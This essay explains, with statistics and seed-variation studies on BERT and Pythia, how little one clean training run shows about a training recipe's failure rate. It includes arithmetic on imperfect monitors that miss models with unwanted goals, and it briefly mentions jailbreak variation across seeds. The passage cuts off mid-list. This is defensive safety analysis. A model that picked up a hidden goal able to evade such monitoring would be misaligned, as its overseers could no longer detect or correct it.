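# What one training run can show about the runs that were not made

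## The question, and the arithmetic of a single run

A large AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights, feeds the network small batches of data or tasks, and after each batch shifts the weights a little in the direction that would have improved the result. Training a frontier language model, one at the leading edge of capability, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) that developers working at that scale have to make design decisions about models they can train only once.

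Because of the cost, a developer trains a model only once, watches it throughout and finds nothing wrong. The developer could have repeated the training with different random numbers, or with one choice slightly altered. The question is what the one run can show about the runs that were not made.

Some vocabulary is needed first. The recipe is everything the developer chooses about training: the network's architecture, the data, the reward, and settings such as the size of each adjustment. The recipe leaves some matters to chance, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data, and a single number, the seed, fixes how those fall out. A run is one execution of a recipe with one seed. Another run of the same recipe with a new seed is a replicate. (König and colleagues count the seeds as part of the recipe. Keeping the two apart makes it easier to say which of them changed.)

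During a run, the model passes through a sequence of states called its trajectory, and the developer saves copies of some of them, called checkpoints. A branch is a new run that starts from a checkpoint and differs in some way from that point on. Monitoring means testing and inspecting checkpoints, outputs and the activity inside the network during the run. A run is clean if monitoring found no sign of the unwanted trait. The model may still have the trait, particularly if it appears only off-distribution, on inputs unlike those in training and in the usual tests.

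Most of the traits at issue are run-level traits, which are properties of the whole trained model, such as a goal it pursues. Even if a tester asks one model ten thousand questions, the answers are all evidence about whether that one model has the goal, so each run supplies only one observation of the trait.

### A model and the recipe behind it

"This model lacks the trait" and "this recipe yields models that lack the trait" are different claims. The first is about a model the developer has and can keep testing. The second is about the recipe's failure rate, meaning the share of all possible seeds that would yield a model with the trait, and nearly all of those seeds will never be used.

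Thousands of papers had reported on BERT, a language model from Google, but most used a small number of released copies. This made it hard to know whether a finding held for BERT's training procedure or only for the copy that researchers had downloaded. To help researchers tell which, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021, *The MultiBERTs*) trained 25 models with one recipe, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's chips, which is little enough computing to repeat.

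One of their tests concerned gender bias. A system built on top of each model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, in sentences about 60 occupations. Its accuracy hardly varied with the seed, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points. The bias measure was the correlation, across occupations, between the gender lean of the system's answers and the real gender balance in US labour statistics. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed. Some of this spread came from training the added system, but a large part came from the seed of the underlying model. Someone who had trained only the run at 0.1 could have correctly reported that the model showed little of this bias, but would have been wrong to attribute that to the training recipe.

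A developer needs only the first claim to release this model. But the argument depends on the second claim once the developer trains a successor the same way, another laboratory copies the method, or someone cites the clean result as evidence that a safety technique works.

### The run that nobody made

Statistics has a standard framework for such questions, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls Rubin's model after the statistician Donald Rubin. Units are the things a treatment can act on, and each unit u has two potential outcomes, Y_t(u) if it receives the treatment and Y_c(u) if it receives the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. If a fourth grader spends the year on the new arithmetic programme,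 for example, we never learn what that student would have scored under the standard one.

For training, the natural unit is a seed and the treatment is a change to the recipe. König and colleagues define the effect of a change as the expected outcome under the altered recipe minus the expected outcome under the original. Their "ideal experiment" is to train many models with the change and many without it, then compare the averages. Unlike with the fourth grader, a developer can start again from the same seed under the other recipe and come close to seeing both outcomes. The obstacle is usually the cost of the second run, so the developer must either pay for it in full or assume its outcome.

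Holland describes two ways around the Fundamental Problem, and both apply here. The first is to assume that units are alike, so that the outcome for one can stand in for the outcome of another. Laboratory scientists routinely do this after preparing specimens until they look identical in every relevant respect, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. A developer who judges a training recipe by one clean run makes the same assumption about seeds. In the BERT runs, the assumption would have worked well for accuracy and badly for bias, and a single run could not have shown this difference.

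The other way is to estimate an average over many units instead of the effect on a single one. Sellam and colleagues did this when they tested a remedy for the bias. They trained each of the 25 models a little further on text in which gendered pronouns were randomly swapped, and the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. The individual values overlapped considerably, ranging from 0.1 to 0.7 without the remedy and from 0.0 to 0.4 with it, so a researcher with one treated model and one untreated model from different seeds could easily have concluded that the remedy increased the bias. Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 models from scratch on the altered text, which lowered the average to 0.19, but even with 25 runs on each side they could not establish that this was a real improvement on 0.26.

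Holland acknowledges that if an effect varies widely from unit to unit, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit that somebody cares about. A developer about to launch one very expensive run faces this problem. An average over seeds gives the expected result for that run, but the actual result can fall anywhere in the spread across seeds.

### Counting clean runs

Let p be the recipe's failure rate. Suppose for now that monitoring never misses the trait, so every clean run is a good run, and that the runs use independent seeds. Then the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ.

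Medicine met this problem long ago, in small trials where no patient suffers the side effect that the doctors fear. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive what such a trial implies, and the derivation carries over unchanged. The upper limit is the failure rate at which a string of n clean results would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

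p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After a single clean run, the 95% upper confidence bound on a recipe's failure rate is 0.95. A recipe that spoils 19 models out of 20 still produces a clean one 5% of the time, so one clean run excludes, at the 95% level, only recipes that fail even more often. Lowering the confidence level does not help much, since the bound is 80% at 80% confidence and 50% at 50% confidence. With one clean run, the bound always equals the confidence level, which the analyst picked before seeing any data.

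By the same equation, the number of clean runs needed for a tighter bound is the logarithm of 0.05 divided by the logarithm of 1 − p, rounded up. Lowering the upper limit to 5% takes 59 clean runs, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons of a shortcut. After n operations without a given complication, for n above 30, the risk may still be as high as about 3/n.

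A handful of runs can rule out a high failure rate. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that was expected to cause some hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at the dose in question. If seven patients given an added protective treatment all kept their hearing, that would be enough to conclude with 90% confidence that the rate under the treatment was below 31%. Failures that occur in one run in twenty or one in a hundred take many more runs to rule out, and those rates are not negligible for a model in wide use.

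A bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, illustrate this with a case from one author's family. A newborn girl tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the "cautious" upper limit for the test's false-alarm rate, her chance of having the disorder was about 2%. Using the average rate that the evidence and medical opinion supported, it was about 5%. Overestimating the false-alarm rate therefore meant underestimating her chance of having the disorder. A developer deciding whether to replace a model with a fresh run could make the same mistake, since an inflated failure rate for the fresh run would favor keeping the old model.

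Estimating the failure rate p requires a prior, which states how likely each value of p seemed before the run. The simplest prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the average starts at one half. A clean run reweights each value by 1 − p, the chance of a clean run at that failure rate, and the average falls to one third. This is a case of Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession, which uses the same prior and gives the chance that the next run fails as 1/(n + 2) after n runs without a failure.

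The figure of one third depends heavily on the prior. Winkler and colleagues compared several priors that statisticians regard as neutral and found that they give conflicting answers when the data contain no failures. One common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near 0 and near 1, and it gives a one in four chance that the next run fails after one clean run. The table shows the results for both priors beside the 95% bound.

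| Clean runs, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that the next run fails, uniform prior | Chance that the next run fails, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 45% | 14% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 25 | 11% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Winkler and colleagues would use neither prior, because both give even odds that the failure rate exceeds one half, which nobody believes in most applications. They recommend a prior that reflects what people know. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging, given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The 3/n shortcut puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%. With a prior based on the old agent's known risk, 15 in 10,000, they get an upper limit of 0.11%. Most of that confidence comes from the old agent's long record. A developer can use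 earlier runs of similar recipes in the same way, but at a new scale those runs will be of smaller models. König and colleagues identify the step from small models to large ones as the main weakness of evidence from small models, and experiments on small models cannot by themselves establish that their results carry over.

A more realistic prior for a safety question might have only two possibilities. Suppose the recipe either never fails or fails 20% of the time, and the developer gives these even odds. The expected failure rate is then 10%. A clean run is certain under the first hypothesis and has an 80% chance under the second, so after one clean run the probability of the bad recipe falls from 50% to 0.4/0.9, or 44%, and the expected failure rate falls to 8.9%. The change is small because a recipe that fails one time in five still produces mostly clean runs. Reducing the probability of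 the bad recipe below 5% would take 14 clean runs in a row. This calculation is valid only if the developer discloses every run of the recipe.

### A hundred checkpoints of one run

The formula assumes independent draws, but the checkpoints of one run share their starting weights and data order, and each develops from the one before. A developer who gets clean results at a hundred checkpoints therefore can't put n = 100 into the formula to bound the failure rate at 3%.

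Researchers who study patients grouped by doctor face the same difficulty. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) describes a trial in which four physicians each recruited 32 patients, 128 in all. Patients of the same physician tend to resemble each other, and even a slight correlation of 0.017 reduced the 128 patients to the equivalent of 84 independent ones. Adding physicians helped much more than adding patients per physician. Sixteen physicians with 10 patients each gave about the same statistical power as four with 80 each, with half as many patients in total.

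The formula behind these figures is short. Take m measurements from one group, each with the same variance v, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is (v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r). For independent measurements it would be v divided by their number. Equating the two gives the effective sample size, the number of independent measurements that would carry as much information:

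m / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Faes, Molenberghs and colleagues (2009) show in *The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method* that the same expression holds for yes-or-no data, such as whether a trait was found. Here the group is the run and the measurements are its checkpoints. With m = 100 and r = 0.9, the effective sample size is 100/90.1, or about 1.1. Saving more checkpoints would barely raise it, because as m grows the expression approaches a ceiling of 1/r, also about 1.1. If each run has the trait at all of its checkpoints or at none, r is 1 and the hundred checkpoints count as one observation.

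According to Faes and colleagues, the ceiling exists because every pair of measurements has the same correlation, however far apart they are. If the correlation fades with distance, there is no ceiling, and a long enough series can provide any amount of information. If neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9 and it fades steadily with distance, a hundred checkpoints provide about as much information as 6.2 independent measurements. Loosely treating these as six runs would put the bound on the failure rate near 38%.

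Which pattern fits training depends on whether the effects of chance events early in a run fade, and researchers disagree about how strong this path dependence is. Even the fading pattern may overstate what one run can show. It assumes that training keeps sampling afresh from the same set of possibilities, but a model early in training may lack the trait only because it cannot yet do what the trait requires.

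### A monitor that misses some bad runs

So far every run with no detected problems has counted as a good run. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical trials, warns against making the same assumption when a trial reports that "no serious adverse effects were seen". It tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the trial followed, and for how long.

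Let s be the detection rate, the chance that monitoring flags a run whose model has the trait, and assume that it never raises a false alarm. Take 1,000 runs of a recipe that fails 20% of the time, with a monitor that catches 80% of the failures. Of the 200 bad runs, 160 set off the monitor and 40 pass. All 800 good runs pass too. So 40 of the 840 clean runs are bad, or 4.8%. In general a share p(1 − s) of all runs is bad and passes, a share 1 − p is good and passes, and the chance that a run which passed is bad is

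p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

If s is 0 this is simply p, since a monitor that catches nothing adds no information. If s is 1 it is zero.

The hundred checkpoints do help here, because each one is another chance to catch the trait in this particular model, which raises s. How much s rises depends on why checks fail. If ten checks each catch half of the bad runs and fail independently, together they miss about one bad run in a thousand, but if they all miss the same runs, they still miss half, as a single check would.

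An imperfect monitor also weakens the inference about the recipe. The chance of a clean run is now 1 − ps, so the earlier bound applies to the product ps, and the bound on p is 1/s times as large. With a monitor that catches half of all bad runs, 59 clean runs bound the failure rate at about 10%, compared with 5% for a perfect monitor. Unless the monitor catches at least 95% of bad runs, a single clean run excludes no failure rate at the 95% level, because even a recipe that fails every time would get past the monitor more than 5% of the time.

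The same calculation applies to the claim about the model and the claim about the recipe. The developer described earlier gives even odds to a recipe that never fails and one that fails 20% of the time, and now adds a monitor that catches 90% of bad runs. Before the run, the chance that its model will be bad and the recipe's expected failure rate are both 10%. After a clean result, the chance that this model is bad falls to 1.1%, but the recipe's expected failure rate falls only to 9.0%. With a perfect monitor, the chance that this model is bad would fall to zero and the recipe's expected failure rate to 8.9%.

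## Models that score alike and generalise differently

The calculations above use invented failure rates. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) used 100 copies of BERT to measure how much the seed matters in practice.

Each copy started from the same released BERT model, which had already been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. McCoy and colleagues then fine-tuned each copy, training it briefly on one task. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small output layer on top of BERT.

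The task was to read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or leaves the matter open. The copies were trained on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 such pairs. On MNLI pairs held back from training, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average, so the seed seemed to make little difference on this test.

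The same 100 models were then tested on HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) had introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It consists of sentence pairs that a model will get wrong if it judges by shared words and ignores sentence structure. For example, the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor", because the first can be true without the second. A model that answers "entailed" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise will get this pair wrong.

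On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across the 100 copies. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives the results for all five kinds of pair in which the shared words are misleading. In every row the correct answer is "not entailed".

| Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
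| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Every copy failed on the last kind, so any single run would have been a fair guide to the recipe. On the other four, a single run could have given almost any impression of it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* had reported a single figure of 0% for BERT on the doctor-and-lawyer kind of pair, which the 100 later runs showed was the bottom of a wide range.

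### Two rules that fit the same data

Training reduces the loss, which measures how far the model's answers on the training examples are from the correct ones. If two rules give the same answers on those examples, they have the same loss, and nothing in the training favours either one. For example, one MNLI pair has the premise "Finally she turned back to him" and the hypothesis "She turned to him". A model that understands the sentences will answer "entailed", and so will a model that only checks for shared words.

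McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted the MNLI training examples that distinguish the two rules. They found 2,158 examples that support the shared-words shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261 examples, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning an exception for negation and keeping the shortcut for everything else. The other 128 make up about one in 3,000 training examples. If two models differed only in which rule they used, their accuracy on the training data would differ by about 0.03 percentage points.

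Because the data does little to distinguish between the rules, the starting weights and the order of the examples can determine which one a run learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen think it likely that the loss has many low points that a network like BERT is equally prone to reach, so that chance differences early in training determine where a run ends up. They expected runs to vary even more if the pretraining were repeated too.

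Changing the training data can remove the ambiguity. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT was therefore able to learn the better rule, but the examples in MNLI had not favoured that rule strongly enough. When the researchers left some kinds of pair out of the added examples, BERT handled some of the missing kinds well but scored 0% on at least one other. A developer also has to notice the ambiguity before making this change.

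Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied a cleaner version of the problem in *Sometimes I am a Tree* by training small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. A model could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the same question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but only the second gives a grammatical question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". All the questions in the training data were of the ambiguous kind, while other sentences in the data made the models more likely to learn one rule or the other.

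Across 50 seeds, every model reached perfect accuracy on in-distribution questions, with similar training loss. Each run that settled followed one rule consistently, scoring either about 100% or about 0% on off-distribution questions. With some mixtures of training data, the settled runs split between these two outcomes. In other runs, off-distribution accuracy fluctuated throughout training, while training loss and in-distribution accuracy stayed steady. So a steady training curve does not show that a model has settled on a rule, and a model that has settled may follow a different rule from one trained on the same data with another seed.

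### Barriers between models

If chance sends runs to different low points of the loss, it should be possible to find the boundaries between them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for such boundaries among the same 100 BERT models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. Think of each possible setting of the weights as a place in a landscape, with the loss as its height. To see whether models A and B lie in the same valley, they mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions,

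θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1,

and measured the loss of each mixture on ordinary MNLI examples. If the loss stays low all the way from A to B, the models share a valley, usually called a basin. If it rises on the way, there is a barrier between them. The height of the barrier is the largest value, over all α, of

L(θ(α)) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)],

which is the loss of the mixture minus the loss one would expect from averaging the two models' own losses. As the distance between two models, Juneja and colleagues took the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them.

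Juneja and colleagues sorted the models by these distances, without using any HANS results, and found two clusters. On the misleading pairs in the table above, the 12 models in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6%, and the best of them reached only about 16%. Those in the larger cluster averaged 30.1%, which is still well below guessing. On MNLI, the smaller cluster averaged 83.9% and the larger 84.4%. Juneja and colleagues describe the models in the smaller cluster as treating a sentence like an unordered bag of words, and those in the larger cluster as making some use of sentence structure.

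A model's cluster seems to become fixed during training. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster during fine-tuning, but models near the middle of either cluster moved further in. Juneja and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to predict early which shortcut a model will end up using. This would be useful to someone monitoring a single run, but the method needs other runs for comparison, because a barrier lies between two models. They also tried a measure that needs only one model, sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around the model's low point, but it predicted the HANS score poorly.

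It is unclear how common such clusters are. Even among the BERT models, those near the boundary between clusters behaved somewhat like the models on the other side. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, did much better on HANS and showed no clear clusters. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, 47 of 48 BERT models shared one basin, and the exception generalised best. If one seed in 48 gives such an exception, a researcher who trained ten models would miss it about 80% of the time.

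### Outcomes with two peaks

The same kind of split bears on a long-running dispute about how language models gain abilities as they get larger. Performance on most tasks improves smoothly with size, but on some it stays near zero and then jumps. Some researchers think that these abilities need a model of a certain size. Others think that the jumps come from scoring that gives no credit for nearly right answers. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They point out that plots of performance against size usually show only one model at each size, whereas they trained many models at each size.

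Zhao and colleagues used two tasks to test whether small networks could handle longer problems than they had seen in training. For addition, the networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and the test used 40-digit numbers. For counting, they trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and the test used sequences of 60. The researchers trained 200 networks of each size on addition and 250 on counting, changing only the random seed. At many sizes the scores had two peaks, with one group of networks scoring high, another scoring low, and few in between.

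This explains how one recipe can yield very different growth curves. A researcher who trains one network at each size draws one outcome from each size's distribution. The curve jumps suddenly if the draw at one size comes from the low peak and the next from the high peak, but it rises smoothly if the draws keep coming from the same peak and that peak moves up gradually. On the counting task, seed 93 produced one of the sharpest jumps and seed 205 one of the straightest lines, with the same data and settings. The same seed number gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so seed 93 is not inherently prone to jumps.

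Although these curves were erratic, the share of seeds that succeeded mostly changed gradually with size. But the high peak in the addition task appeared abruptly once networks had three layers, which suggests a minimum size for learning the skill. On the counting task, making the networks wider lowered the share of successful seeds over part of the range.

All-or-nothing scoring could have created the two peaks, so Zhao and colleagues also used a graded measure. For each test problem, they took the model's loss on the symbol it predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all problems. The addition results still had two peaks.

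Training a large language model hundreds of times was not feasible. Instead, researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the half-billion-weight version. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near 0%. At 10%, they split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above, and beyond 20% no group remained near 0%. A version three times as large had no group near 0% even when exam questions made up only 10% of the mixture.

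These experiments are weaker evidence about full training runs than the number of seeds suggests. The 80 models shared almost all of their starting weights. Because guessing among four options scores 25%, the main difference between the groups was whether a model had learned to give its answer in the required form. But the distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, so a developer could not have told from the loss that the models differed on the exam.

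Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in complete pretraining runs, which they report in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a set of language models released with many checkpoints, and examined ten seeds at each of five sizes. In one test the model had to continue a repeated sequence of digits. The skill appeared suddenly, at a different point in each run, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. At the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten seeds learned it. (By the earlier formula, ten successes out of ten still allow a failure rate of up to 26%.)

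Scale seems to remove the problem for simple skills like this one. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) also report in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that larger models' predictions grow more alike late in training. But scale may help less when the data are consistent with two different rules. Zhao and colleagues also repeated the question-forming experiment with 80 seeds per setting. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% off-distribution, apparently because they were too small to apply either rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks were better at following a rule but still differed in which one they followed. A goal that a model picks up in training may be more like this choice between rules than like a skill that it either has or lacks, although nobody has shown this with six-layer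 networks.

Two-peaked outcomes put a hard limit on what a single run can show. If the outcomes had one narrow peak, a model's score would roughly predict the scores of its replicates. With two peaks, a network that scores 100% could come from a recipe under which nine in ten seeds score 100%, or from one under which nine in ten score 0%. The network could be identical in both cases, so further tests of it could not tell the two recipes apart.

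### What monitoring could have caught

Monitoring could have caught much of the problem with BERT. HANS can be run on any checkpoint of a fine-tuned model, and the best of the 100 copies scored only 55% overall on the misleading pairs. A developer who had trained any one of these copies could have used HANS to find that it did not reliably tell who did what to whom. But someone first had to suspect that models were judging by shared words and write sentences on which that shortcut fails. The MNLI scores alone would not have revealed the problem in any of the 100 runs.

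Scores on those HANS pairs ranged from 5% to 55% across the copies, with a mean of 28%. A developer with only one copy would have seen a single score and could not have learned the spread from HANS.

Looking inside a model might reveal its rule even when nobody has a test like HANS. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small networks to recognise correctly nested brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also correctly nested, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. All 270 scored at least 99% on ordinary strings. On strings with equal numbers but incorrect nesting, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data could change accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

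Li and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the parts of a network that control which earlier symbols it draws on. In some networks, a head picked out the places where more brackets had closed than opened. The researchers could find such a head using only ordinary strings, and its presence was a good predictor of how the network would treat the unfamiliar ones. Among the networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule. A monitor that looked for this kind of head would detect 68% of the networks that followed the rule.

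Li and colleagues established this link by comparing many networks, and studying only one could have been misleading. Researchers often disable a head to find out what it does. When Li and colleagues disabled one type of these heads, the networks became better at following the nesting rule. Someone with a single network could reasonably have concluded that the head was a sign of the opposite rule.

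## Fifty pretraining runs of the Pythia models

The models in the previous section disagreed mostly where their training data fitted more than one rule. Ordinary pretraining leaves less room for this, because the model has to predict hugely varied text and the text itself determines which predictions are good. Researchers who have repeated pretraining with new seeds have found the runs very similar. Their results are the best reason to expect a repeat run to resemble the one a developer already has.

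The largest set of such runs uses the Pythia models, which come from the research group EleutherAI and range from 14 million to 12 billion weights. The developers explain in *Pythia* (2023) that they trained one copy at each size because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine more copies of each of the five smallest models (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights). With the five originals, this makes ten seeds per size and 50 runs in all.

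Every run of a given size used the same settings and the same collection of English text. Each run took 143,000 steps, with about two million tokens (words or pieces of words) per step. The seed determined the starting weights and the mix of text in each batch. The new runs produced about 7,000 checkpoints, 154 from each, so researchers can compare the models throughout training as well as at the end.

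### Equal scores, different answers

On eight multiple-choice tests, models of the same size scored about the same whatever their seed, except for two runs at 410 million weights. Four of the tests were so hard that every model did no better than guessing, so the agreement on those tests is uninformative. On the other four, a developer with any one run other than the two outliers could have predicted the scores of its replicates well.

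The individual answers were less alike. Van der Wal and colleagues compared them question by question using Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

By the end of training, κ between seeds was about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. If models choose each of four options equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Each model's own answers kept settling until the end of training, but κ between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. A developer could therefore watch a run settle on its answers without learning whether a replicate would give the same ones. Refusals show a similar pattern. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues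 (2026) gave many pretrained models the same safety training. They found that two copies of one pretraining run refused nearly the same harmful requests (a correlation of 0.98), while copies from different pretraining seeds agreed less (0.81).

To compare what happens inside the models, van der Wal and colleagues trained probes. These are small classifiers that try to read information, such as a word's part of speech or the topic of a text, from a model's internal activity. For the seven kinds of information they tried, the probes began to succeed at about the same point in training whatever the seed. So the seeds made similar information available, but two runs could still store or use it differently. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think that they do. It compares how models distribute their attention over the tokens of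 a text. Agreement was 0.82 between Pythia models with different seeds, against 0.97 between a model and its instruction-trained version. (The Pythia comparison covered longer stretches of text, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

Gender bias was the measure closest to a trait a safety team might care about, and it varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests were too small or too poorly made to be reliable, and that the models did not really differ much. They may be right, but the 25 BERT models also differed widely in gender bias, so the Pythia models may really differ too.

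The last comparison concerned the phases of training. The researchers summarised the weights at each checkpoint with 14 statistics, such as their average size and spread, and fitted a statistical model that sorts checkpoints into five states. Of the 50 runs, 48 passed through the states in order and never went back. At 160 million weights, the last three changes of state came near steps 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, typically differing by less than 2,000 steps between seeds. The timing was least regular in the largest models, with 410 million weights, where the first three changes varied by more than 20,000 steps even without the two unusual runs.

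### Two outliers in fifty

To find runs that had gone wrong, van der Wal and colleagues used the four tests on which every model beat guessing. They looked for runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten seeds at the same model size. They found two, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights. These were also the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss).

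The accuracy rule alone could have missed a failure that affected more of the runs. If three runs in ten had failed equally badly and the other seven had all scored the same, the failures would have raised the standard deviation so much that each lay only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, and the rule would have flagged none of them. The absence of loss spikes in the other 48 runs is therefore useful further evidence that they were sound.

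Two outliers in 50 runs give an estimated outlier rate of 4%. The table shows how uncertain this estimate is. Its limits are calculated in the same way as the earlier bounds, but with 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one end.

| Runs | Outliers | Estimated rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five sizes | 2 of 50 | 4% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| 410 million weights | 2 of 10 | 20% | 2.5% to 55.6% |
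| The four smaller sizes | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |

The 4% figure rests on the assumption that size makes no difference. If so, there would be a 3.7% chance that both outliers were among the ten largest models, and an 18% chance that both were the same size. This is weak evidence that the rate rises with size. A developer who had made only one of the eight ordinary runs at 410 million weights would have had no sign that perhaps one replicate in five would go wrong.

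Long before their test scores fell, the two bad runs entered the third of the five states too early and never made the usual move to the fourth. This early sign was of little practical use, because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of the run, to reliably predict a run's final performance from its sequence of states. They also standardised the 14 statistics across the ten seeds, so the method compares a run with its replicates, which a developer with a single run does not have.

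States fitted to smaller models might avoid this problem. Those from the 31-, 70- and 160-million-weight models accounted for more than 90% of the variation in final performance among the 410-million-weight runs. However, that figure comes from a regression on only ten runs, two of them extreme. At 160 million weights, where no run failed, the states accounted for 3% of the variation. The method seems to detect failed runs but to explain little of the ordinary variation among sound ones.

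A loss spike is visible in a plot of the training loss, so ordinary monitoring would have caught both failures and neither run would have counted as clean. The outlier rate is therefore a poor guide to the failures that matter most in this inquiry, which leave the loss and the usual test scores unchanged.

### Comparing predictions token by token

Test scores are a coarse measure, and researchers have also compared the predictions themselves. In an early example, *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five models with 124 million weights each, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. At 222 checkpoints of each run, they measured the model's surprisal on a million tokens of unseen text. Surprisal is −log₂ P(w), where P(w) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

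After the first 1,000 of a million steps, the correlation between any two runs' surprisals stayed above 0.95. The learning curves of individual tokens also matched, including temporary setbacks in which a model got worse at predicting a token. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other curves. Each run used the data in a different order, so the setbacks could not have come from the particular batch a model was training on. Chang, Tu and Bergen infer that models can learn some things only after they have learned others. This is encouraging for a developer with one run, because it suggests that much of the trajectory would recur if the run were repeated. Rare tokens were less predictable and varied more from run to run.

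A high correlation can hide real differences, as Fehlauer and colleagues point out. Two models that rank tokens in the same order will have highly correlated surprisals even if one is far more confident than the other. They therefore measured the distance between seeds by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If models P and Q each assign a probability to every possible next token s, the divergence at that point in the text is

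KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) × log₂[P(s)/Q(s)],

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. If only two tokens are possible, and P gives them 90% and 10% while Q gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.53 bits.

Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds at each Pythia size and averaged the divergence over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text. They found four phases:

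- Until about step 16, the models give nearly equal probability to every token, and the distance between seeds barely changes.
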